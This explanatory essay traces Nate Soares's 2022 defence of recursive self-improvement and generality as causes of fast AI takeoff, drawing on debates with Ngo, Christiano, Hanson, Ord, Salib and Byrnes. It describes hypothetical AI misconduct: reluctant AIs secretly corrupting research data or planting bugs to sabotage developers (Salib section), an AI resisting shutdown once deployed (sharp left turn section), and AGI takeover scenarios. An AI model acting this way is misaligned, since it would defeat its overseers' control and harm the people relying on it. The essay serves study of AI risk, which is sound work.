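# Nate Soares on recursive self-improvement and general intelligence as causes of fast AI progress

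## What Soares argued in 2022 and whom he was answering

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own abilities, including its ability to make further improvements. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an AI beyond some level of ability would be smart enough to make itself smarter, and would then find more improvements to make, until it far surpassed people. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* starts from his proposal.

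Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He became the best-known proponent of the view that self-improvement would take AI far past human ability in a very short time. By 2022, some of his colleagues in the field thought this emphasis on self-improvement was a mistake. The strongest AI systems came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and none had become strong by rewriting itself. On 12 June 2022, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the critics in a post on the online forum LessWrong. His defence bears on the larger question of what, if anything, would make AI quickly move far beyond human ability. The cause could be an AI's work on itself, or a jump in general ability like the one that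 separates people from chimpanzees. There may also be no jump, with AI systems gradually speeding up AI research.

GreaterWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes a system that improves itself, and so makes steady gains, from one that also gets better at improving, so that each step brings a larger gain than the last. Human history does not count as recursive by this definition because, although people have passed down knowledge and tools for about fifty thousand years, the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed the same.

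A seed AI, a term Yudkowsky coined, is a small, well-understood AI built to take over the work of improving itself. The Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* page describes a program that would understand its own source code, start with very little intelligence and rewrite itself over many rounds without human help. Seed AI is one particular design, but AIs of other designs might also undergo recursive self-improvement. Self-modification means an AI changing its own code, design or weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), as distinct from helping people to build its successor. Usage has drifted, however. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) quotes Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who in June 2026 used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor.

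Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it fast or slow depending on its length, but they disagree widely about what counts as fast. Yudkowsky called fast takeoff "FOOM", and by his own summary, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces, he meant a local jump over weeks or hours. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth instead. Under his definition, which Cunningham also quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the world economy took about fifteen years to double.

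### The charge

Soares traced the complaint to Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI. In a written exchange that Ngo and Yudkowsky published in November 2021, Ngo told Yudkowsky that his early writing had relied too heavily on one "very powerful abstraction", recursively applied optimisation, and had considered too little how messy such abstractions get in the real world. Ngo raised this partly because Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster rested on another clean abstraction, consequentialism, the idea that a powerful AI will choose its actions by working out which ones lead to outcomes it prefers. Ngo thought that if the first abstraction had led Yudkowsky to misjudge how powerful AI would be developed, there was reason to trust the second less.

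Yudkowsky granted that he had missed the possibility of making progress by applying ten thousand specialised chips to a problem, which few people talked about in 2008. When that worked, it was "a way of getting powerful capabilities without RSI", and he thought it left the argument about self-improvement as good or bad as before. He compared himself to a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users and then fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to write the app. The company's analysis of scaling may have been correct, but the company never reached that stage. He called this kind of error "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter" and blamed his own partly on his audience. They took Hanson's objections to fast takeoff seriously, so he had worked on answering Hanson and had neglected the chance that reality would differ from his own view in the opposite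 direction from Hanson's.

Ngo rejected the distinction. He said such an argument has an unstated premise, that "nothing else will break this abstraction or render it much less relevant". Once that premise is included, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that one learns to say such things out loud. But a few minutes later he disputed Ngo's reading of the old texts. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AIs would go much further "once they got far enough", not how they would reach human-level generality. He still held that a sufficiently smart AI would go FOOM once people lost control of it.

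### The post of 12 June

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* took up the dispute seven months later. Soares wrote an outline, his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded it, and Soares edited the result, which is written in Soares's voice. He warned that the tone felt defensive and explained that he had recently had this argument three times. Critics had made the same complaint about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, two other ideas that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used to dwell on. They thought these ideas were so obvious that anyone who spent years on them must have misunderstood where the real debates lay. Orthogonality is the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AIs with very different goals would want many of the same means to them, such as resources.

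Soares begins his reply by describing the people MIRI had to answer when he joined the field in 2013 or 2014. They said that AGI, an AI with human-level general ability, was impossible, could not exceed people by much, or would be good by nature. He also names two opponents from around 2008. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue indefinitely, even after AGI could contribute to AI research. Hanson attributed human power to culture and doubted that superintelligences could outstrip the rest of humanity.

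Self-improvement understandably looked like the right answer to both. Kurzweil's curve came from human researchers working at human speed, so there is little reason to expect the same slope once the researchers themselves are getting faster and smarter. An AI that can rework its own mind can also make gains without learning from everybody else.

From this Soares draws the post's central distinction. The "weighty conclusion" of the talk about self-improvement was that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust", never "expect seed AI". In 2022 he held that this conclusion was still true and that recursive self-improvement was a correct argument for it.

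Soares's big update over the preceding decade was about the likely order of events. He now thought people might "fumble their way to AGI" that could do extraordinary things before it did much work on itself. The first AGI's mind might be so complex and kludgy that the AGI could not understand how it worked. It might still solve nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines, well enough to kill everyone. Self-improvement would then be possible in principle, but it would come too late to matter because everyone would already be dead.

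Critics could still say that MIRI should have skipped the obvious and written for the savvier readers of the future. Soares had some sympathy with this, but he preferred to filter arguments by validity rather than obviousness, because people differ so much in what they find obvious. By his account, almost everyone discussing AGI in 2010 was saying obviously false things, so it made sense to publish the obvious replies. If those replies had since become widely accepted, that was in good part because people had argued for them. He also doubted that they were accepted throughout machine learning, and named David Silver of DeepMind, whom he had heard on a podcast, as a likely dissenter. This is a fair defence of making the argument, but a weaker defence of the amount of attention it got, which was at least half of Ngo's complaint.

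Soares conceded that MIRI's staff had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, and that they lost "Bayes points" for it, meaning informal credit for having put more probability on what then happened. He said the early and narrow predictions of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had come out better. He recalled that at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 he put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to AGI at between 10 and 40 percent. He thought that he and Yudkowsky changed their minds more than many around them after the Go program AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016. Even in 2022, he considered it likely but not certain that something like deep learning would produce the first AGI.

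He also advised asking a theory's proponents what they expect before announcing that events have refuted them. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. People had cited its acceptable answers to simple ethical word problems as evidence that alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want, was easy after all. Soares wrote that MIRI would have predicted those answers too, because it had never thought that answering such problems was the hard part. He had been offering predictions on request since 2015, but few people had asked for them.

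The advice is sound as protection against caricature, but its limit became clear when a commenter asked Soares for five-year forecasts. He replied that he found it much easier to predict the result of a particular experiment than to say what the field would achieve in the near term. Ngo had similarly asked Yudkowsky in 2021 what successful advance predictions Yudkowsky's theory of intelligent agents had produced, and was not satisfied with the response.

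### Whether MIRI meant to build a seed AI

A LessWrong member who later reviewed Soares and Bensinger's post disputed its history. Soares had described self-improvement as mainly a way to show sceptics how capable AI could become. The reviewer replied that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI itself, and supported this with two quotations. Around 2006, the institute sought funding on its website for a long-term project to create "recursively self-improving AI that displays true general cognition". In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the themes of their long 2008 exchange in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital (LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists both the exchange and the debate). Yudkowsky said there that he and his colleagues tended to picture the future as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a small team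 of programmers has some deep insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and spends a while in the basement building an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, after which an intelligence explosion follows.

Older documents strengthen the reviewer's case. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) chose seed AI as his method and proposed a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. He said explicitly that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. Yudkowsky (2001) described an approach very unlike deep learning. In *Milestones for GISAI*, he told a mailing list that the builders first had to get the parts of the AI working in isolation, and then get them all working together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, whose every step the designers had worked out in advance.

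Soares concedes part of this. He says that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off, and he explains why it seemed reasonable. In 2003 neither deep learning nor anything else worked well, so one might think that progress had to wait for an understanding of intelligence, and that someone with that understanding could build a small, clean system and leave the hard work of improvement to it. A footnote adds that such a system need not have meant coding everything by hand or reasoning by deduction alone. Soares leaves out the intention to build one, which matters because an organisation that raises money to build a seed AI is much more committed to the idea than a forecaster, who can easily drop a top guess. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay from the same month as Soares's post, presents Yudkowsky's career as a series of such commitments, with a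 "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" guiding the work at each stage.

There is also evidence for Soares's account. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute turned from accelerating AI to managing its risks in 2005. In a note on his website from about 2006, Yudkowsky said that he no longer considered the theory in his 2002 chapter on general intelligence useful for building an AI from scratch. Cunningham takes the definition of seed AI from that chapter. The Singularity Institute's 2011 *Strategic Plan* gave its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, whoever creates it. Yudkowsky's remark to Ngo about Hanson's audience also fits the claim that opponents shaped what MIRI argued in public.

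But the dates suggest that opponents were not the whole explanation. Yudkowsky had his plan for a seed AI in 2000, eight years before the long debate with Hanson. The sceptics can explain why so much of the public argument around 2008 was about self-improvement, but not why the idea was central to the institute's thinking in the first place. Soares, who admits that he was not around in those years, seems to be right about the public argument but to have passed over the idea's earlier importance to the institute. The reviewer concludes only that the plan to build a seed AI was the reason "at least in part".

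### What a sufficient cause shows

The logical half of the defence does not depend on anybody's motives. If self-improvement, once under way, is enough to take AI far beyond people, then showing that it will not come first does not refute the conclusion that AI will get that far. Self-improvement may come later, or something else may get AI there sooner. But showing that self-improvement will not come first is not evidence of another route, so anyone who expects AI to surpass people without it needs separate evidence. Soares offers some, in the game-playing program AlphaZero, but he spends only a few lines on it.

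Ngo's unstated premise is that nothing else will overtake self-improvement. The claim that AI can end up far above people does not need this premise, so Soares is right to call the argument for it correct, provided that self-improvement really is sufficient. But the order of events matters a great deal to what the first dangerous AI will be like, how much warning people will get and which research is worth doing now. An argument from self-improvement to a conclusion about any of these does need the premise, and deep learning did overtake self-improvement. The plans of 2000 and 2006 were decisions about which research to do, so the premise mattered to them.

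Soares's wording also shifts. When he states the weighty conclusion, he says AI will "rapidly" leave humans behind, but he later calls self-improvement a very conservative argument for the claim that AI blows past human culture "eventually". The later claim is much easier to defend, because the claim about speed needs some account of how much each round of improvement yields and how long it takes, and he gives none in this post.

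He does not argue there that generality, the ability to master many fields including ones a system was not trained for, drives takeoff. He makes that claim in his replies to comments and in a post three days later on the "sharp left turn", his name for the point at which an AI's capabilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. On 12 June he also saw "a decent chance" that self-improvement would play an important early role, because he thought it "entirely plausible" that people could use the first general reasoners to improve their own architecture and get a big boost. He expected a system that was improving itself to be even harder to understand and align.

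## How self-improvement could speed up AI, and what that argument proves

Soares called the argument from recursive self-improvement correct but didn't say how much each round of improvement yields or how long it takes. I. J. Good's 1965 argument has the same two gaps. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

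That last step is the doubtful one, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and its successor may improve by even less. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the gains add up to only twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers called the premise that would rule this out the "proportionality thesis". Under this thesis, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted both men and posed an open problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI's thinking improves when it uses that thinking to improve itself.

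He also thought that Good had assumed far more than the argument requires. An AI has to be good at building AIs, but it could still be poor at other things, such as charming people. Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion would take much more than clever optimising software, but significantly less than a fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems in parallel.

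### One improvement leading to the next

Some improvements don't lead to further ones. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, can make itself faster by optimising its own code, but optimising it again brings no further gain. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond. By contrast, if an investor puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, the investment grows 4 percent a year and reaches about $219,000 after twenty years.

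Yudkowsky took his measure of reinvestment, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In a simplified model of AI, k is the average number of new improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.8 and the AI starts with one improvement, the next round brings an average of 0.8 improvements, the one after that brings 0.64, and the total never passes 1/(1 − 0.8), which is five. If k is 1.2, each round brings more improvements than the last. The twentieth round after the first improvement brings about 38 more, for a total of about 225.

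Yudkowsky sketched a future for each range of k. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many problems, exponentially more computing yields only a linear gain, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself might get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the next return only to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, in which AIs gradually add to a world economy that already reinvests its gains. An "intelligence explosion" requires both a k well above 1 and quick reinvestment, so the AI would have to improve by rewriting software or renting servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

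Hanson's historical example of a fizzle, given early in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (MIRI's 2013 book of the 2008 exchange), was the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how fast a project's output becomes its input. A better mouse did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains, whereas an AI would be improving itself. This is a real difference, but it shows only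 that k could be higher for an AI than for Engelbart, not that it is above 1.

### How long a round takes

k does not measure how long a round takes. Twenty rounds at k = 1.2 take twenty weeks if a round lasts a week and twenty years if it lasts a year. Yudkowsky's own example is the first man-made chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in December 1942, where k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same k and no need for the late neutrons, doubling would still have taken about 1,155 rounds, but those rounds would have lasted a tenth of a second in total.

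Paul Christiano raised this objection under Soares's post. He expected k to pass 1 well before takeoff without anything dramatic happening, because people and their AI tools would already be improving AI together, slowly at first and then faster. In his view, the timescale was therefore what needed estimating.

In 2008 Yudkowsky tried to make the argument without an estimate. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* that an AI feeding its gains back into itself should either "peter out" or go FOOM, because a gentle takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter pointed out that the growth rate m in the post's own interest equation, dy/dt = my, can take any value, so speeds range continuously from slow to fast, and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate m. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that the human timescale is a narrow range, so an AI's progress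 would probably be either faster or slower. That would be reasonable if the AI's initial rate of progress could be anything, but as another reply observed, people do all the early work of improving it, so its progress starts on the human timescale.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest treatment of timing. The paper, which the research group Forethought published on 28 August, focuses on how long each cycle of self-improvement takes. Ord begins with the equation that economists tend to use, dA/dt = cAʳ, where A is the AI's ability and c is a constant (unrelated to Yudkowsky's k). Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is even slightly higher, A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and treats that date as a sign that the model must fail before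 then.

He then replaces cAʳ with any positive function f(A), which reveals a kind of growth that the usual equation doesn't show. The examples below set the constants to 1 and start from an ability A₀ greater than 1.

| Growth | Condition | Example of f(A) | A at time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | f(A)/A is constant | A | A₀ · e^t |
| Faster than exponential, always finite | f(A)/A rises without limit, but the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity is infinite | A · log(A) | A₀^(e^t) |
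| Infinite in finite time | The same integral is finite | A² | A₀/(1 − A₀t) |

The integral adds up the time that each small gain takes. If the sum is finite, an endless climb fits into a finite time.

In these smooth equations, the middle row covers only a narrow range of cases between the other two. It becomes the normal case once Ord accounts for improvement coming in rounds. Designing and training a new model can take months, and the model cannot help with the next round until it exists. Only finitely many rounds of fixed length fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the steps become.

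Ord calls the length of round n the generation time, Tₙ, and writes ΔAₙ for the gain in that round. He proves that A goes to infinity in finite time exactly when the sum of all the Tₙ is finite and the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite. If Tₙ shrinks as 1/n, A won't reach infinity in finite time even if the AI multiplies its ability by 2 to the power A in every round. If Tₙ shrinks as 1/n^1.01, a gain of 1/n per round is enough.

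The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing a better training method might take months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes so little of the system that he expects the gains to run out quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AIs that shorten the training of their own successors, but they did not suggest that training times could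 keep shrinking indefinitely. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while automation shortens generation times, settle into a much steeper exponential once they can get no shorter, and finally level off.

So a k of 1.2 with rounds of equal length gives steady exponential growth, like compound interest, at a rate that depends entirely on the length of a round. The growth rate rises only if the rounds get shorter or k increases. As Ord says, none of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only sped up research tenfold and kept it there, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

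### Whether the returns are high enough

In a comment on Soares's post, DragonGod argued that a fast takeoff needs increasing returns to reinvested intelligence, and that nobody had shown that AI research yields them.

A growth economics model that Ord describes makes this objection precise. In the model, progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. A second number, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers, making them more efficient is equivalent to adding researchers, and the exponent r in the equation dA/dt = cAʳ is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8, for example, growth is explosive when β is 0.5 (r = 1.3) but slower than exponential when β is 0.9 (r = 0.9).

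Ord points out that A in this model stands for computing efficiency, so the model describes explosive growth in cheap labour and leaves out AIs getting smarter. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. But measuring r over a few years would not show whether growth will run away, because that depends on the returns at levels of ability no AI has reached.

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mostly from evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to make. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. He concluded that most of the regular growth curves that fit history lead to FOOM. But evolution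 did not use the brains it had built to design the next ones, so its record is weak evidence of how fast a designer runs out of good ideas. Yudkowsky had himself called this sort of biological analogy "always fraught" in 2008. The argument from self-improvement therefore proves only that AI will pull away quickly if returns stay high over a long range and each round of improvement is short, and Good's reasoning establishes neither condition.

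### Improving a mind that nobody understands

Soares thought the self-improvement loop might start late, because the first AGI could be too messy to understand itself. In a reply to Christiano, he said that self-improvement is easier to start in a "clean mind" than in a huge opaque model, and that AI developers did not seem to be on track to build clean minds. His median guess was still that some self-modification would play a part. If it did not, he would conclude that the AI was too messy for the gains to be worth the effort.

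Likewise, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on recursive self-improvement, neural networks would probably have a harder time improving themselves than a seed AI would. In 2008, a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* guessed that a working AI would have a small core of code, which people had already optimised well, and that the mind itself would be a vast mass of learned numbers. He thought that as the AI improved, the complexity of those numbers might grow faster than its ability to understand them.

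In 2023 DragonGod asked whether recursive self-improvement had any relevance to deep learning. Training finds a large model by a kind of search, and nobody designs the parts, so the model has no tidy components to inspect and rewrite. He still expected AIs to help build better successors. But each successor needs a new training run, and the largest runs can cost tens of millions to billions of dollars, which limits how quickly AIs can improve this way.

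The best reply is that an AI doesn't need to understand its own weights to improve itself. One commenter compared the weights to compiled code and said that the real source code is the architecture and the training program, which an AI could improve as human engineers do. Another pointed to tools, since people are very bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads but have written programs that solve them. Commenters on Soares's post added that even an opaque model is software, so its owner can copy it, run it faster and test a change immediately.

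These replies seem right about whether a loop is possible, and they weaken Soares's reason for expecting it to start late. They do less to show that the loop would be fast. A thousand copies of an AI get in one another's way, as a thousand people do. An AI can test a new tool within minutes, but testing a new training method still requires a training run.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

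All of this assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes that assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to the AI that would create it, since a smarter successor with different goals could compete with its maker for resources or destroy it.

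Giving the successor the same training objective would not remove the danger, because AIs often learn goals that only resemble the one they were trained on. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, an AI that valued bending wire into paper clips might produce a successor that valued casting them instead. Exact copies would not be safe either if each cared only about the clips it made itself.

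Salib then considers the order in which AIs will gain three abilities. Most people can understand the danger of a more capable AI, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs gain these abilities in that order, an AI that can improve itself will already understand why it should not, and will wait until it can align its successor. He predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

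Much depends on that condition. Salib accepts that self-improvement is "not a necessary condition for doom", and that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves. Developers can also use AIs that have no view on self-improvement to write code and run experiments for the next model. Salib sees serious danger in this but does not count it as self-improvement. Ord does, even when people still do almost all of the work. Reluctant AIs would have to do more than abstain to stop developers. Salib suggests that they might corrupt research data or plant bugs in the code, in which case the plateau would depend on AIs secretly sabotaging the people in charge of them.

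## How general ability could cause a jump without self-improvement

Soares would expect AI to leap past people even if, as Salib predicts, AIs declined to improve themselves. Under the post of 12 June 2022, Christiano told Soares that he seemed to rule out the "normal, boring" world, in which ordinary research keeps making AI better. Soares agreed that he did not expect that world, but said that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He argued from evolution that natural selection, itself a boring process, had pushed humans past certain thresholds, levels of ability beyond which progress or impact rises abruptly. Some other process, neither natural selection nor self-improvement, then produced many further gains. Soares expected that such shocks could happen again.

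### Which threshold comes first

Christiano had understood MIRI to be saying that a jump depends on k, the number of new improvements that each improvement makes possible, passing 1. Soares answered that the important threshold is whichever one an AI crosses first. It might be the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, the point at which that particular AI can improve itself, or something nobody can foresee. He doubted that self-improvement would come first, because developers did not seem to be building clean minds. He still expected some self-modification, and thought that self-improvement would add to the gains from any such jump.

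Soares also apologised, guessing that he or Yudkowsky, or both, had caused the confusion by conflating the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds. A recollection by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, supports this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he recalls that the sudden takeoff in Yudkowsky's old "brain in a box" scenario came from self-improvement. Critics who thought the old argument relied on self-improvement had therefore read it correctly. Soares's newer argument reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, so it needs its own evidence.

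Three days later, in *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares named the event he had in mind the "sharp left turn". He guessed that some team would eventually get an AI whose skills carry over so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. In a footnote, he wrote that recursive self-improvement is one way this could happen, but that humans surpass other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to improve themselves this way. He meant "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

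### Why many abilities would arrive together

According to Soares, many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold no matter what people are adding up. An AI that has learned them well enough can use them in fields where nobody trained it. Humans got to the Moon this way, even though evolution had never selected them for skill at rocketry.

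Christiano asked why anyone should expect thresholds here, and a commenter who shared Soares's view gave several reasons. Science often has moments when many things suddenly make sense together. Inventing a technology or founding a field is a step from nothing to something, and one discovery often opens the way to others. Above all, humans used the same mental abilities for biotechnology, astrophysics, economics and topology, rather than evolving separate ones for each, and these fields appeared within a few decades or centuries of one another. An AI that could do one science could therefore probably do the rest, and all the resulting advances together might have an enormous effect even if no single one did.

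The first half of this is convincing, since people use the same brains for every science. The timing is weaker evidence. Humans already had much the same anatomy and intelligence 100,000 years ago, so the near-simultaneous arrival of the sciences did not follow a change in the brain. Soares's example has the same problem. He points out that humans far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, but they began to do so only after a very long period in which their brains hardly changed.

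Generality matters to Soares's case for danger because he expects alignment to fail just as capabilities spread. False beliefs and bad plans cause failures in any field, so improving an AI pushes it towards good thinking in general, but nothing similar pushes its goals towards the ones its developers wanted. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them hunger and sexual desire, which worked well enough at the time. But people later invented condoms, and learning about genes did not make them want as many descendants as possible. Likewise, an AI that had learned to accept shutdown in training might resist it once it understood that staying on would serve its goals. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) explains the opposite argument, made by the alignment researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People usually find it easier to know what they want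 than how to get it, so an AI could learn their preferences about things that nobody can yet do. That would help only if the AI came to share those preferences firmly enough to keep them when its options changed greatly, which Soares doubts.

### What separated people from chimpanzees

The analogy works only if whatever separated humans from chimpanzees could still happen suddenly to an AI. Hanson's explanation suggests it could not. When Yudkowsky pointed to the better architecture of the human brain, Hanson replied that this looked like a one-time gain from allowing knowledge to accumulate in a culture. In his view, people are powerful because each generation starts from what earlier ones learned, and an AI would depend on the same painstakingly gathered knowledge.

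Ngo took this further in notes that he and Yudkowsky added to their 2021 exchange. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently, so he doubted that the underlying way of thinking had changed much. He thought chimpanzees already had a good deal of general intelligence but had not evolved to use it for skills such as developing technology. They lacked a range of small adaptations that make people good at learning from one another, and without accurate learning a culture cannot build up. Developers train AIs on the products of human culture, including huge amounts of language, from the start, so later systems cannot get a large, sudden gain from gaining access to that culture.

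Ngo described this as a more specific version of a point Christiano had made. Evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for technology, so chimpanzees' inability to build machines shows little about what steady selection for that ability would have produced. AI developers, however, select for useful skills at every stage, so if a small change could make a model much better at science, they would probably have found part of the gain in an earlier, weaker model.

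In answer, Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed picture than Ngo's of what today's architectures were missing, but would not set it out because a convincing and correct list would help people build AGI. That may be responsible, but it leaves others with nothing to check. Carl Shulman, another participant, offered a reply that people can examine. He suggested that AIs might develop forms of "super-culture" that don't work for humans, and that a modest fall in the error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning could bring very large gains in engineering, management or strategy. Soares listed the objections about culture and about evolution's lack of foresight in his post of 15 June, but said he would not argue with them there.

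Byrnes gives the fullest answer to the argument from culture. In 2023 Pope argued, much like Ngo, that humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, that language models are already on the human side of that divide, and that no comparable jump therefore lies ahead. Byrnes replies that science requires people to produce and pass on ideas, but also to select the good ones and keep building on them without limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense and their judgement improves as they go.

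Byrnes thought that public AI models at the time had this combination only to a slight degree. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, and a scientific community can remove it from the textbooks. A model's correction lasted only as long as the text it was working on, unless developers trained it again. Access to human culture gives an AI existing ideas, but not the ability to discard bad ones and add new ones on its own. If Byrnes is right, Ngo and Pope have ruled out a jump from gaining access to culture, but not a more important jump from gaining this ability.

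Even so, Byrnes rejects evolution as a close analogy for training AI. He prefers a story about Ev, an imaginary designer who gives humans a powerful ability to learn and some innate drives, such as a taste for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, leaves, and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Evolution plays no part in the story, but Ev is still surprised, because humans have invented options she never tested. Byrnes notes that AI developers, unlike Ev, can supervise their systems as they go. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, and mentions perhaps a couple of years. That is slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky originally described, but it would still leave governments little time to react.

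### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, Yudkowsky had an example of very fast progress without self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules, without any human games, and improved by playing against itself. Within three days it had surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess the same way. Byrnes explains that the program can do this because it contains a perfect simulator of the game and can always tell who has won, so it never runs out of reliable training data.

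Yudkowsky counted the result against Hanson on three grounds. Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to hold back any rapid gain, but DeepMind discarded all of it and got a stronger player. Hanson also expected a single laboratory to depend on components from many other firms, but AlphaGo Zero was a fairly simple design from one. Progress was also fast. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so much better than people that further contests seemed pointless. Most of Yudkowsky's case for FOOM had been about self-improvement, but he now concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

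However, Go is a closed game whose rules allow unlimited practice with perfect feedback, which a company strategist or a biologist never gets. Yudkowsky answered that people had played the same closed game for centuries and still learned it slowly. This is a fair reply about human learning, but it does not show that an AI could learn as fast in fields where each lesson requires an experiment. He also accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Its success shows that ability in one field can rise sharply, but Soares's argument depends on ability in many fields rising together.

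Another reply, which a commenter under Soares's post attributed to Christiano, is that Go was not a competitive industry. When many firms are already spending heavily on a problem, they tend to find the easy gains early, and each advance is smaller. The commenter suggested that a jump could still come from a deeper kind of intelligence, which has less value in its early stages and might get little attention while the industry competes over a shallow kind that sells well.

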